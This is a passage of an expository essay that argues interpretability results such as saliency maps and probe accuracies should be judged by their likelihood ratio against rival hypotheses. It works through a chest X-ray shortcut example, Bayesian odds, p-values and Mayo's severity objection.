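# Judging interpretability evidence by how well it discriminates between hypotheses

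## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its methods produce heatmaps, scores, lists of internal features and sometimes plain sentences. People use these explanations to decide whether to trust a network, so it matters whether the explanations are right. Checking them is hard because nobody has an independent record of how the network reached its outputs to compare them with.

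A classifier is the simplest network to start from. It takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class ("greyhound", "soup bowl"). The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular input, so they change with each photograph. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight and activation and still not know why the greyhound score was high.

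An interpretability method takes a trained network, usually with one or more inputs, and returns something small enough for a person to read.

### The main families of methods

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributes to the model's output. Given an input with p features and a chosen class, they return p relevance scores (Molnar, *Saliency Maps*). Some methods, such as LIME and SHAP, hide or alter parts of the input and record how the class score changes. Others compute the gradient ∂S/∂x, which for each pixel is the rate at which the class score S would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly.

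A saliency map shows an image's attribution scores as colours over its pixels, typically warm where the scores are high. Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, follows the gradient back only to one of the network's later layers. That layer's grid is much coarser than the image, so the maps look like soft blobs.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activations. They might run thousands of sentences through a language model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell past tense from present. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about tense, although the network may never use that information.

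A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name. Potts points out in *Methodological disaster zone* that pushing the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time makes its copy of the activations imperfect, but that without this pressure it could produce a perfect copy that explained nothing.

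A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They usually support this claim with interventions, in which they change an input or an internal activation and observe the effect on the output.

### Convincing versus accurate

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. Its output will read like a person's reasons because its training rewards that, but nothing makes the output reflect what the model being explained computes. Large language models that explain their own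 answers raise a similar worry. Their training favours coherent and helpful replies, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, so they can easily produce explanations that sound reasonable.

Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

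When people rate explanations for faithfulness, their ratings can only measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg extend this point to studies that test whether explanations help users do a task. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the first kind of highlight more convincing, trust the correct answers more often, and perform better, even though none of the highlights accurately explain the model's behavior.

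They would prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than require it to be perfect. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always differ from the model somewhere, and a critic can always find a counterexample.

Saliency maps show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A person judges a map by whether it marks what they would look at. Where a radiologist would look on an X-ray depends on the X-ray and the radiologist, not on the network. Scoring the map numerically has the same problem. A radiologist outlines the diseased area, and a researcher measures how far the outline overlaps with the hot region of the map, often by dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. The network affects this score only through the map. A program that coloured in the lungs on every chest X-ray, without using a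 network, could score very well on lung disease.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a milder form of this problem in real methods. Gradient-based methods tend to emphasize edges, which also catch the human eye, so the maps tend to look sensible whatever the network is doing. A vivid picture also makes viewers feel they have understood, whether or not it is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspection by eye to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already believed.

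Molnar gives an example of how hard it is to judge a saliency map by looking at it. He ran three saliency methods on a photograph of a dog with a book, which a network had classified as a greyhound. Two of the maps marked the dog and some odd patches around the book. The third, from Grad-CAM, marked only the book. Most people would reject the Grad-CAM map, and they may be right. But they would reject it because they know what a greyhound looks like, and the network may have learned something else.

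### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Plausibility is nonetheless a very common criterion for evaluating explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new methods for explainable AI (XAI) between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included any quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility at all to evaluate or optimize explanation methods.

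Their central objection is that human explanations are the wrong standard for judging explanations of a model. Human labels are a reasonable standard for testing a classifier's predictions, because the classifier is meant to match them. An explanation is meant to show how the model reaches its decisions, which may be very different from how a doctor does.

A second part of the argument concerns what Jin and colleagues call misleading explanations, which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. If researchers keep the same network and choose the method that gives the most plausible maps, they make the maps more persuasive for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jin and colleagues tested 16 methods on a brain tumour task, and the methods with higher average plausibility produced a larger share of misleading explanations. This result follows almost directly from the definition of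 "misleading", which includes high plausibility, but it does confirm that nothing in the methods kept plausibility down when the network was wrong.

They also prove a small theorem about doctors working with an AI. In the simplest setting, the doctor either accepts the AI's suggestion or decides alone, and a more plausible explanation makes acceptance more likely. Suppose plausibility has no connection with whether the AI is right, and the doctor accepts a share a of its suggestions. The team's accuracy is then

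a × (accuracy of the AI) + (1 − a) × (accuracy of the doctor).

This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the better of the two. Assigning every case to the more accurate one would do at least as well, without any explanations.

Plausible explanations may sway even experts. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 brain scans with the help of an AI and its heatmaps. The surgeons scored each map from 0 to 10 for how closely it matched their clinical judgement. The average was 6.45 in the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 in the 95 that did not. The gap is large, but surgeons who had already reached the same grade as the AI may have scored its map more generously. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each case was, which does not rule this out.

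They argue that a given map's plausibility depends on the map and on human knowledge, while its faithfulness depends on the map and on the model, so once we have the map, its plausibility score adds no information about its faithfulness. That is correct, but it leaves open whether plausible maps are more often faithful than implausible ones. When a network does use the diseased area, we would expect more plausible maps to be more faithful too. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, reports what looks like such a case. It compares two methods on a lesion detector, using 150 synthetic mammograms in which the location of every lesion was known. Ablation-CAM scored higher than Eigen-CAM on both plausibility and fidelity, the paper's term for faithfulness.

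Lago and colleagues therefore keep plausibility as one of four criteria, with consistency, fidelity and usefulness to doctors. They would test plausibility before fidelity, but this order fails in their own example of a flawed classifier, which uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A map that marks this information is faithful but implausible, so screening for plausibility first would discard the method that exposed the flaw. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation criteria, also keeps plausibility, because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. This is a fair reason to want plausible explanations from a network already known to be sound, but it doesn't help in finding out whether the network is sound.

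Jin and colleagues still see a use for plausibility, as a means to an end. If maps look plausible when the AI is right and implausible when it is wrong, a doctor can use them to catch errors. The relevant measure is then the correlation between plausibility and correctness, not average plausibility. For the 16 methods on the tumour task, they report correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4. An implausible map can also flag a bias or, when the prediction is right, point to something doctors have missed. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation to a statistical test, which nobody should design to favour the conclusion that the model is fair.

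### What the map would have looked like otherwise

Suppose a hospital has a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The network may use the lungs, or it may use a tag in the corner of the image that shows which hospital took the X-ray. The tag would work quite well if one hospital had far more pneumonia patients than another. An engineer runs a saliency method, and the map highlights the lungs.

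The tag example is realistic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34% of one system's images and about 1% of the other's. A separate network could identify the hospital system almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Ranking the X-rays for pneumonia by hospital system alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pneumonia network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

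So the engineer should ask what the map would have looked like if the model had used the tag. If the method would then have marked the tag, the map of the lungs is good evidence that the network uses the lungs. If the method would have marked the lungs anyway, perhaps because it responds to strong outlines and a chest has many, the map is no evidence of this, however well it matches a radiologist's drawing. The engineer can't tell which is the case from this map alone, but could find out by applying the same method to a network known to rely on the tag.

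A network can use the organ and the shortcut together. *Mask of Truth* describes a model that detected enlarged hearts partly from the heart and partly from pacemakers. A shortcut can also be spread across much of the image. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 patches and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital. Some of those patches almost certainly lie over the lungs, so a map could mark the lungs, correctly show where the network got its information, and still come from a network that was identifying the hospital.

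Researchers often don't ask whether a plausible explanation is also faithful. Alharbi (2026), in *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification*, presents Grad-CAM maps for 15 test scans, observes that they centre on lung tissue and avoid text annotations, and concludes that the network's accuracy comes from medically relevant features and not from spurious correlations. That follows only if a network that relied on spurious correlations would have produced different maps, and the analysis includes no such network. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, is more careful about what its maps can show. Clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heatmaps at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but all 100 came from correctly classified images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns of an "illusion of interpretability",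 particularly when maps agree with clinical intuition.

The engineer's question applies to every family of methods and leads to a general standard. An interpretability result is evidence for a hypothesis about a network only to the extent that the result would have been less probable under a rival hypothesis, meaning a different account of the network under which the result could also have occurred. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true. A result with a ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and this can be the case even for a beautiful map. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it. On this view, researchers should judge a heatmap, a probe's accuracy or a written explanation by how much it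 would have changed if the network had worked differently. They can often find this out by running the same method on a network that does work differently.

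## The likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence

The engineer in the pneumonia example is choosing between two hypotheses. H1 is that the network relies on the hospital's tag, and H2 is that it relies on the lungs. The result, E, is a map that marks the lungs. The engineer wants to know Pr(H1 | E), the probability that the network relies on the tag given this map. This is easy to confuse with the likelihood of H1, Pr(E | H1), which is the probability of such a map if the network relies on the tag.

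Bayes' theorem connects the two:

Pr(H1 | E) = Pr(E | H1) × Pr(H1) / Pr(E)

Pr(H1) is the prior probability, meaning how probable H1 was before the map came in. Pr(E) is hard to work out, because it covers every way the map could have arisen, including ways nobody has thought of. Fortunately it cancels. Writing the same equation for H2 and dividing gives the odds form of the theorem:

Pr(H1 | E) / Pr(H2 | E) = [Pr(H1) / Pr(H2)] × [Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)]

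The odds of H1 against H2 after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The result affects the odds only through this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, whatever they were at the start.

A result can be very probable under a favoured hypothesis and still be no evidence for it, because it may be just as probable under the alternative. Nearly everyone with pneumonia has a heartbeat, but finding a heartbeat is no reason to suspect pneumonia. A researcher who says that a map is just what a sound network would produce has left out how probable the same map would be if the network were unsound.

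### The law of likelihood

The law of likelihood turns this arithmetic into an account of evidence. A result favours H1 over H2 if it is more probable under H1 than under H2, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, credits the law to the philosopher Ian Hacking. The statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall built a school of statistics on it. Its members, the likelihoodists, want a measure of evidence that does not depend on prior probabilities, which can differ between people.

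Royall separated three questions that people often confuse: what to believe after an observation, what to do, and what the observation shows about hypothesis A versus hypothesis B. The likelihood ratio answers only the third. In Titelbaum's medical example, a positive test multiplies the odds of a disease by 9. The result is equally good evidence for every patient, but a patient who had a 50% chance of the disease now has a 90% chance, while one who started at 1 in 1,000 is still below 1%.

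The law of likelihood always compares two hypotheses. Royall even denied that an observation can be evidence about one hypothesis alone. On that view, the claim "the map shows that the network uses the lungs" is incomplete because it leaves out what else the network might have been using.

Many people find the logarithm of the ratio easier to work with. The statistician I. J. Good called this the weight of evidence and did the most to popularize it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in 1878. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log odds after a result are the log odds before it plus the weight of evidence. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A ratio of 2 is one bit in favour of H1, a ratio of 1 is zero bits, and a ratio of ½ is one bit against H1. If a fever is twice as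 common in people with flu as in those without it, a fever adds one bit in favour of flu, however rare flu is.

Ratios of different sizes have conventional labels. *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm* (Bickel, 2014) lists ratios below 2 as negligible, 8 to 32 as strong and 128 or more as overwhelming. These cut-offs are subjective, but they give a rough idea of scale.

### The X-ray example with numbers

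All the numbers in this example are invented. The engineer thinks the network probably uses the lungs and gives H1, that it uses the tag, a prior probability of 20%, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The engineer could run the saliency method and see whether the map marks the lungs, or erase the tag from an X-ray that the network has classified as pneumonia and see whether the prediction flips.

| Result | Probability if the network uses the tag (H1) | Probability if it uses the lungs (H2) | Likelihood ratio | Weight in bits | Probability of H1 afterwards |
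|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map marks the lungs | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.08 | 19% |
| Map does not mark the lungs | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 | +0.58 | 27% |
| Prediction flips | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | +4 | 80% |
| Prediction does not flip | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | −2.25 | 5% |

The map of the lungs has a probability of 0.90 under the hypothesis it seems to support, but almost the same probability under the rival. It therefore lowers the odds that the network uses the tag only from 0.25 to about 0.236, which lowers the probability from 20% to 19%. A flipped prediction multiplies the same odds by 16, from 0.25 to 4. Measured in bits, it provides nearly fifty times as much evidence as the map.

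The rows for the results that did not happen are also useful. If the map had missed the lungs, the engineer's probability would have moved only to 27%. Neither result could have made much difference, and the engineer could have worked this out before running the method. Erasing the tag was going to move the probability a long way with either result, up to 80% or down to 5%.

The erasure test is still imperfect. A network that uses the lungs might change its answer because the erased patch is unusual, which is one possible reason for the 0.05. A network that uses the tag might keep its answer because it also uses other signs of the hospital, which would help explain why the 0.80 isn't higher. The final percentages assume that the tag and the lungs are the only possibilities. If there are others, the 80% no longer holds, but the odds between the tag and the lungs are still 4 to 1.

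### Why a hundred similar maps add so little

Someone might suggest that the engineer make more maps, since a ratio of 0.94 slightly favours the lungs and small advantages add up. Multiplying a hundred such ratios together gives about 0.003, or roughly 300 to 1 in favour of the lungs. The probability that the network uses the tag would then drop below one in a thousand, even though the method can barely tell the two kinds of network apart.

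The mistake is to treat the maps as independent. The correct rule for two results is

[Pr(E1 | H1) / Pr(E1 | H2)] × [Pr(E2 | E1, H1) / Pr(E2 | E1, H2)]

where the second factor uses the probability of the second map given that the first has already come out as it did. Suppose the method marks the lungs because a chest X-ray is full of strong outlines. Once it has marked the lungs on one X-ray, it will almost certainly mark them on the next, whichever hypothesis is true. The second factor is then close to 1, and so are the other ninety-eight.

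In an extreme case, the method would mark the lungs on every X-ray for 85% of the networks that use the tag, and on none for the other 15%. For networks that use the lungs, the shares would be 90% and 10%. A hundred maps of the lungs would then have the same probabilities as a single map, 0.85 under H1 and 0.90 under H2. Real methods vary more from image to image, so a few extra maps may add some evidence, but how much depends on how the maps are related as well as how many there are.

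Lawyers have the same problem when witnesses have talked to each other. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, recommends judging pieces of evidence jointly when they depend on one another. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) lists this as a real shortcoming of the likelihood ratio, because several ratios can't be combined without knowing how the results depend on each other.

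Using different kinds of checks is more useful than repeating one, provided they go wrong for different reasons. If the map and the erasure test are independent under each hypothesis, their ratios multiply to about 15, which puts the probability of the tag hypothesis at 79%. Two saliency methods that both follow gradients and favour edges would be a poor pair, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

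### Where the probabilities come from

A trained network is a fixed calculation, and so are many saliency methods. Running such a method twice on the same network and X-ray gives the same map, so it may seem odd to say that the map had a probability of 0.85.

The hypothesis is true of many possible networks, and the probability is the share of them for which the method would give the observed result. Engineers who retrained the same architecture from different random starting weights, or on a different sample of patients, would get a different network each time, and a good number of these might rely on the tag. An invented figure of 0.85 means that the method would mark the lungs for 85% of those that do. The engineer has only one network and doesn't know whether it relies on the tag. Doctors are in the same position with a patient, and a medical test's probabilities come, as Titelbaum notes,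 from trying it on people whose condition is already known. Researchers can similarly try the method on networks that they have built to rely on a tag.

This raises the problem of which networks to count. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it fixes the probability of every possible result, and composite if it covers many possibilities that would give different probabilities. "This coin lands heads three times in four" is simple, while "this coin is biased" and "the network relies on the tag" are composite. The law of likelihood applies straightforwardly only to simple hypotheses. Bickel writes that Edwards and Royall considered only these to avoid the subjective choice of how to weight the possibilities within a composite hypothesis.

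There are two standard ways to extend the ratio to composite hypotheses. One, which Bickel defends as the general law of likelihood, represents each hypothesis by whichever of its members fits the result best. This works poorly for deterministic networks and methods, because any particular network gives the observed map a probability of either 1 or 0. If at least one network that uses the tag would have produced the map, and at least one that uses the lungs would have too, the ratio is 1. The same is true of the flipped prediction, so under this version of the ratio, the engineer's best evidence would favor neither hypothesis.

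The other way is to average over the members of each hypothesis, which gives a Bayes factor. The average needs weights, and they can change the answer. Suppose half the networks that use the tag use nothing else, and the method marks the lungs for 75% of these. The other half also use traces of the hospital elsewhere in the image, some of them over the lungs, and the method marks the lungs for 95% of those. The average is the 0.85 in the table. If nearly all the networks also used these traces, the average would be close to 0.95, and the map would be very slight evidence that the network uses the tag.

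This problem is limited. Whatever the weights, the map's ratio stays between 0.83 and 1.06, so the map is always close to useless. For the erasure test, suppose the prediction flips for 95% of networks that use the tag alone and for 65% of the mixed ones, which again averages to the 0.80 in the table. The ratio then stays between 13 and 19 for any weights. A researcher who doesn't know the right weights can report the range, and in a case like this the range is enough to choose between the two tests.

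Some hypotheses are too vague to use in a likelihood ratio. Titelbaum points out that nobody knows what to expect from an experiment if general relativity is false, because it could be false in so many ways. "The network does not use the lungs" has the same problem. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* asks the defence in a trial to offer an alternative story, such as that the accused was present but did not commit the act, and not just to plead "not guilty". The forum post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* similarly says that forming a likelihood ratio requires understanding each hypothesis well enough to imagine a world in which it is true.

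### Sensitivity, specificity and p-values

Medical researchers describe tests by their sensitivity and specificity, and the likelihood ratio follows from these directly. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the property is present. Specificity is the probability of a negative result when it is absent, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 − specificity. Hence

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

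likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

As a test for reliance on the tag, erasing the tag has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. As a test for reliance on the lungs, the saliency map has a sensitivity of 0.90, which sounds excellent. Its specificity is 0.15, because it marks the lungs for 85% of the networks that don't rely on them, and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. (The table has the inverse, 0.94, because it compares the tag with the lungs.)

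When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, both ratios are 1 and the test is no better than guessing. Some common attribution methods provably cannot do better than this on certain questions. A method that marks the lungs on every chest X-ray, for example, has perfect sensitivity, zero specificity and a ratio of 1. Success on sound networks alone therefore proves little, because it measures sensitivity and leaves specificity unknown.

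Many scientists would report a p-value instead. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is usually that nothing interesting is going on. By convention, researchers often call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

A p-value is calculated assuming the hypothesis is false, so it ignores how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true. Imagine a test for whether a network contains a certain circuit. It comes out positive for 4% of networks that lack the circuit and for 5% of networks that have it. A positive result has a p-value of 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a researcher might report that the circuit is there. But the likelihood ratio is only 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25, because a positive result is nearly as unlikely when the circuit is present as when it is absent.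 Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the network had the circuit should raise that to about 56%.

Titelbaum borrows an example of the same mistake. If John plays soccer, he probably isn't a goalkeeper, since few players are. We then see John keeping goal. This was improbable on the hypothesis that he plays soccer, but it would be silly to conclude that he doesn't.

P-values also depend on how the researcher chooses to summarize the data. Titelbaum describes twenty coin tosses with seventeen heads, in which the longest run of heads is five. For the hypothesis that the coin is fair, counting heads gives a p-value below half a percent, while using the longest run gives about 25%. The likelihood ratio avoids this choice by using the whole sequence, which is about 123 times as probable if the coin lands heads three times in four as it is if the coin is fair. Researchers who test a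 saliency map also have to choose a summary, since there are many ways to reduce its thousands of values to one score. A likelihood ratio avoids this choice only if they can calculate probabilities for the whole map, and in practice they will often have to use a summary instead.

People often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) uses this error as a warning for interpretability. It argues that an explanation is also a statistic, one that summarizes a function instead of a dataset, and that many explanation methods have no agreed interpretation. If trained scientists misread p-values, which have a precise definition, people will misread heatmaps too.

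P-values have the advantage of limiting how often a researcher will reject a true null hypothesis, and they don't require anyone to specify a rival hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues point out that statisticians in some traditions regard these properties as the marks of a good measure of evidence. The most serious objection to the law of likelihood comes from one of those traditions.

### Mayo's objection

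The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends the tradition of judging evidence by the error rates of the procedure that produced it. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Mayo (2014) argues that the law makes evidence far too easy to obtain. Unless a hypothesis made the result certain, someone can always look at the result and then invent a rival hypothesis that did, and under the law the result will favour the rival.

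Royall had himself discussed a case of this. You shuffle a deck of cards, turn over the top card and find the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 for an ordinary deck and 1 for a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, so the ratio is 52 in favour of the trick deck. If the card had been the four of clubs, the ratio would have been 52 in favour of a deck of fours of clubs. So whatever card comes up, there is strong evidence against the ordinary deck. Mayo compares this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

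Royall replied that the objection confuses evidence with belief. The card is strong evidence for a deck made only of aces of diamonds over an ordinary deck. We still believe the deck is ordinary because such trick decks are extremely rare, and a likelihood ratio of 52 isn't enough to overcome that. Titelbaum adds, on the likelihoodists' behalf, that the law doesn't imply that the card counts against the ordinary deck as such. The same card favours the ordinary deck over a deck made entirely of kings.

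Mayo finds it inadequate to rely on low priors to rule out rigged hypotheses. A hypothesis devised after seeing the data may be plausible, so its prior won't always be low. The prior and the likelihood ratio are also the same whether the hypothesis came before or after the data, though we would surely want to treat the two cases differently. And if we rely on priors to catch every rigged hypothesis, we are relying for criticism on the researcher's own opinions, which most need checking.

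Mayo's alternative is severity, which means that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. If nobody has seriously looked for flaws in the claim, or if someone built it to match the data, the evidence is poor however well the two fit. Unlike Royall, Mayo is willing to assess the evidence for a single claim on its own.

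The two approaches agree on the X-ray example. The claim that the network uses the lungs passes the map test, but a network that used the tag would have failed it only 15% of the time, so the test was not severe. The claim that the network uses the tag passes the erasure test, which a network that used the lungs would have failed 95% of the time, so that test was severe. Severity and the likelihood ratio differ mainly when the researcher chooses the hypothesis, or decides when to stop collecting data, after seeing some results. This is because severity, unlike the likelihood ratio, also depends on results the procedure could have produced but did not.

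A piece of mathematics in the paper by Chugg and colleagues helps to show how much of Mayo's objection the likelihoodist has to concede. Suppose H2 is true, and the researcher fixed H1 before the experiment. The average value of the likelihood ratio, taken over all possible results, is

Σ Pr(x | H2) × [Pr(x | H1) / Pr(x | H2)] = Σ Pr(x | H1) = 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 16 or more at most one time in sixteen. So if the network uses the lungs, the chance of a ratio of 16 or more in favour of the tag is at most 6.25%, and in the example it is 5%. The likelihood ratio therefore controls errors without a p-value, provided both hypotheses are fixed before the data are seen. The trick deck fails this condition because it is chosen after the card is drawn, so an ordinary deck always produces a ratio of 52 in favour of *some* trick deck.

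Chugg and colleagues favour a generalization of the likelihood ratio, the e-value, which keeps this protection for composite hypotheses. An e-value is a nonnegative score computed from the data that averages at most 1 under every member of the null hypothesis. They describe it as the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, nobody can expect to make money, so a large payoff is evidence against it. Researchers can also combine evidence from successive experiments by multiplying their e-values, even if the result of one experiment determined whether to run the next. But a large e-value need not support any particular alternative to the null, and interpretability researchers usually want to know what a network is doing as well as to rule out hypotheses about it.

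Bayesians can reply to Mayo by counting the rivals that the inventor could have chosen. There are 52 possible trick decks, one for each card. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the deck is a trick deck, and each kind is equally likely. Drawing the ace of diamonds rules out 51 of them and moves the whole 1% onto the deck of aces of diamonds, so the chance that the deck is a trick deck stays at 1%. The composite hypothesis "some trick deck" gives the ace of diamonds a probability of 1/52, as does the ordinary deck, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

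This diagnosis of the card example seems right to me, but it requires a list of the rival hypotheses, which we usually don't have outside card games.

A researcher might read twenty passages that strongly activate one feature of a sparse autoencoder, then write a label to fit them, such as "disputes over property". Nobody can say how many other labels would have fit equally well, so nobody can work out how far to discount this one. Mayo's complaint applies fully here. The remedy is to fix the label and then test it on passages that played no part in choosing it, which should satisfy both Mayo and her opponents. The trick-deck hypothesis does badly on the same kind of test, because if the card is put back and the deck reshuffled, drawing any card other than the ace of diamonds refutes it.

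Some likelihoodists would rule out rigged rivals before comparing likelihoods. In the comments on Mayo's essay, Michael Lew objected that she had left out Edwards's condition that both likelihoods must come from the same statistical model. Another commenter asked what stops anyone from enlarging the model to include the rigged rival. Lew answered that the larger model would still need a defined probability for every value of its parameters. This requirement makes rigging harder, but a determined researcher could still do it.

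### What a ratio between two hypotheses leaves out

Titelbaum objects instead that the law sometimes favours the wrong hypothesis. In the card game Hearts, players try to avoid hearts and the queen of spades. Suppose the two of hearts would mildly annoy a player, while any other heart, or the queen of spades, would make him angry. You glimpse his new card and see only that it is a heart. The probability of a heart is 1 if he is annoyed and 12/13 if he is angry, so the law slightly favours annoyance, but Titelbaum thinks the glimpse plainly favours anger.

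This intuition has some basis. A heart is 36 times as probable if the player is angry as if he isn't, and only about four times as probable if he is annoyed as if he isn't. But the law is right about the comparison it makes, since the odds of annoyance against anger were 1 to 13 before the glimpse and are 1 to 12 after it. Both hypotheses gained a great deal on the possibility that the card was harmless, and a ratio between the two doesn't measure that gain. Titelbaum concludes that to measure support we need more than likelihoods, either priors or some account of what happens if a hypothesis is false.

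A saliency map may not show whether a network uses the tag or the lungs, but still be good evidence against the idea that it uses the black border of the image. A likelihood ratio near 1 means only that the result does little to help choose between the two hypotheses being compared.

### Likelihoods in interpretability research

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues brought Good's weight of evidence into interpretability, but they use it to generate explanations rather than to check them. When a model predicts flu, for example, the hypotheses are about which disease the patient has, not about how the network works. The method reports how much each symptom, or group of symptoms, counts in favour of flu and against the alternatives. If there are many possible diseases, it rules them out in stages, perhaps bacterial diseases first and then all but one of the viral ones. Each group of symptoms is weighted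 to take account of the groups already counted, by the same rule that applies to repeated maps.

The method also displays the prior odds separately, so that users don't mistake a common disease for one that the symptoms strongly support. An earlier paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), had recommended this separation. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who tried the tool. Most used it successfully, although some struggled with the idea of prior class probabilities. This shows that people can use such explanations, but doesn't establish whether the explanations are faithful.

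*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a conference talk, comes closer to applying likelihoods to hypotheses about the network itself. It assigns priors and likelihoods to rival accounts of how a language model carries out a task. It argues that behaviour is weak evidence for choosing between them, because researchers know little about which strategies language models tend to learn, or about how much the models' performance depends on details such as prompt formatting. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations, can therefore distinguish between accounts that behaviour cannot separate.

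The framework is good, but the conclusion won't hold in every case. In the X-ray example, the behavioural test (erasing the tag and watching the prediction) had a likelihood ratio of 16, while the interpretability method had a ratio close to 1. Those numbers were invented, but the framework doesn't rule them out.

Interpretability papers also draw on other philosophical standards of evidence. In *Evaluating explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use four views of what makes an explanation good, including the Bayesian view. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends combining mechanistic tools with severe tests of behaviour, which is closer to Mayo's view.

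Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and one of their examples is easy to express in terms of likelihoods. A model translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine, and one neuron controls whether the model chooses the masculine form. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and the neuron activates for all of them. It might respond to doctors, in which case the model is choosing a gender by profession and may be biased. Or it might respond to men, in which case the model is choosing the gender correctly. Both hypotheses fit every training sentence perfectly, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many of those sentences a researcher examines. A single sentence about a male nurse would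 be stronger evidence, because the neuron should activate if it responds to men but not if it responds to doctors.

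## Which rival hypotheses an explanation must be tested against

How much a result shows depends on the rival hypothesis it is tested against. A handful of those training sentences would be enough to rule out the hypothesis that the neuron activates at random, but even all of them together cannot distinguish a neuron for doctors from a neuron for men.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a language model's activations, and the probe correctly tells past tense from present in 184 of 200 new sentences (92%). The researcher concludes that the model works out the tense of a sentence and uses it to choose the form of the next verb. At least five other accounts could explain the probe's success, and each is generally harder to rule out than the one before.

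### From luck to a different mechanism

We can easily rule out the hypothesis that the probe performs at chance, because this result is about 10^36 times as probable with an accuracy of 92% as with an accuracy of 50%.

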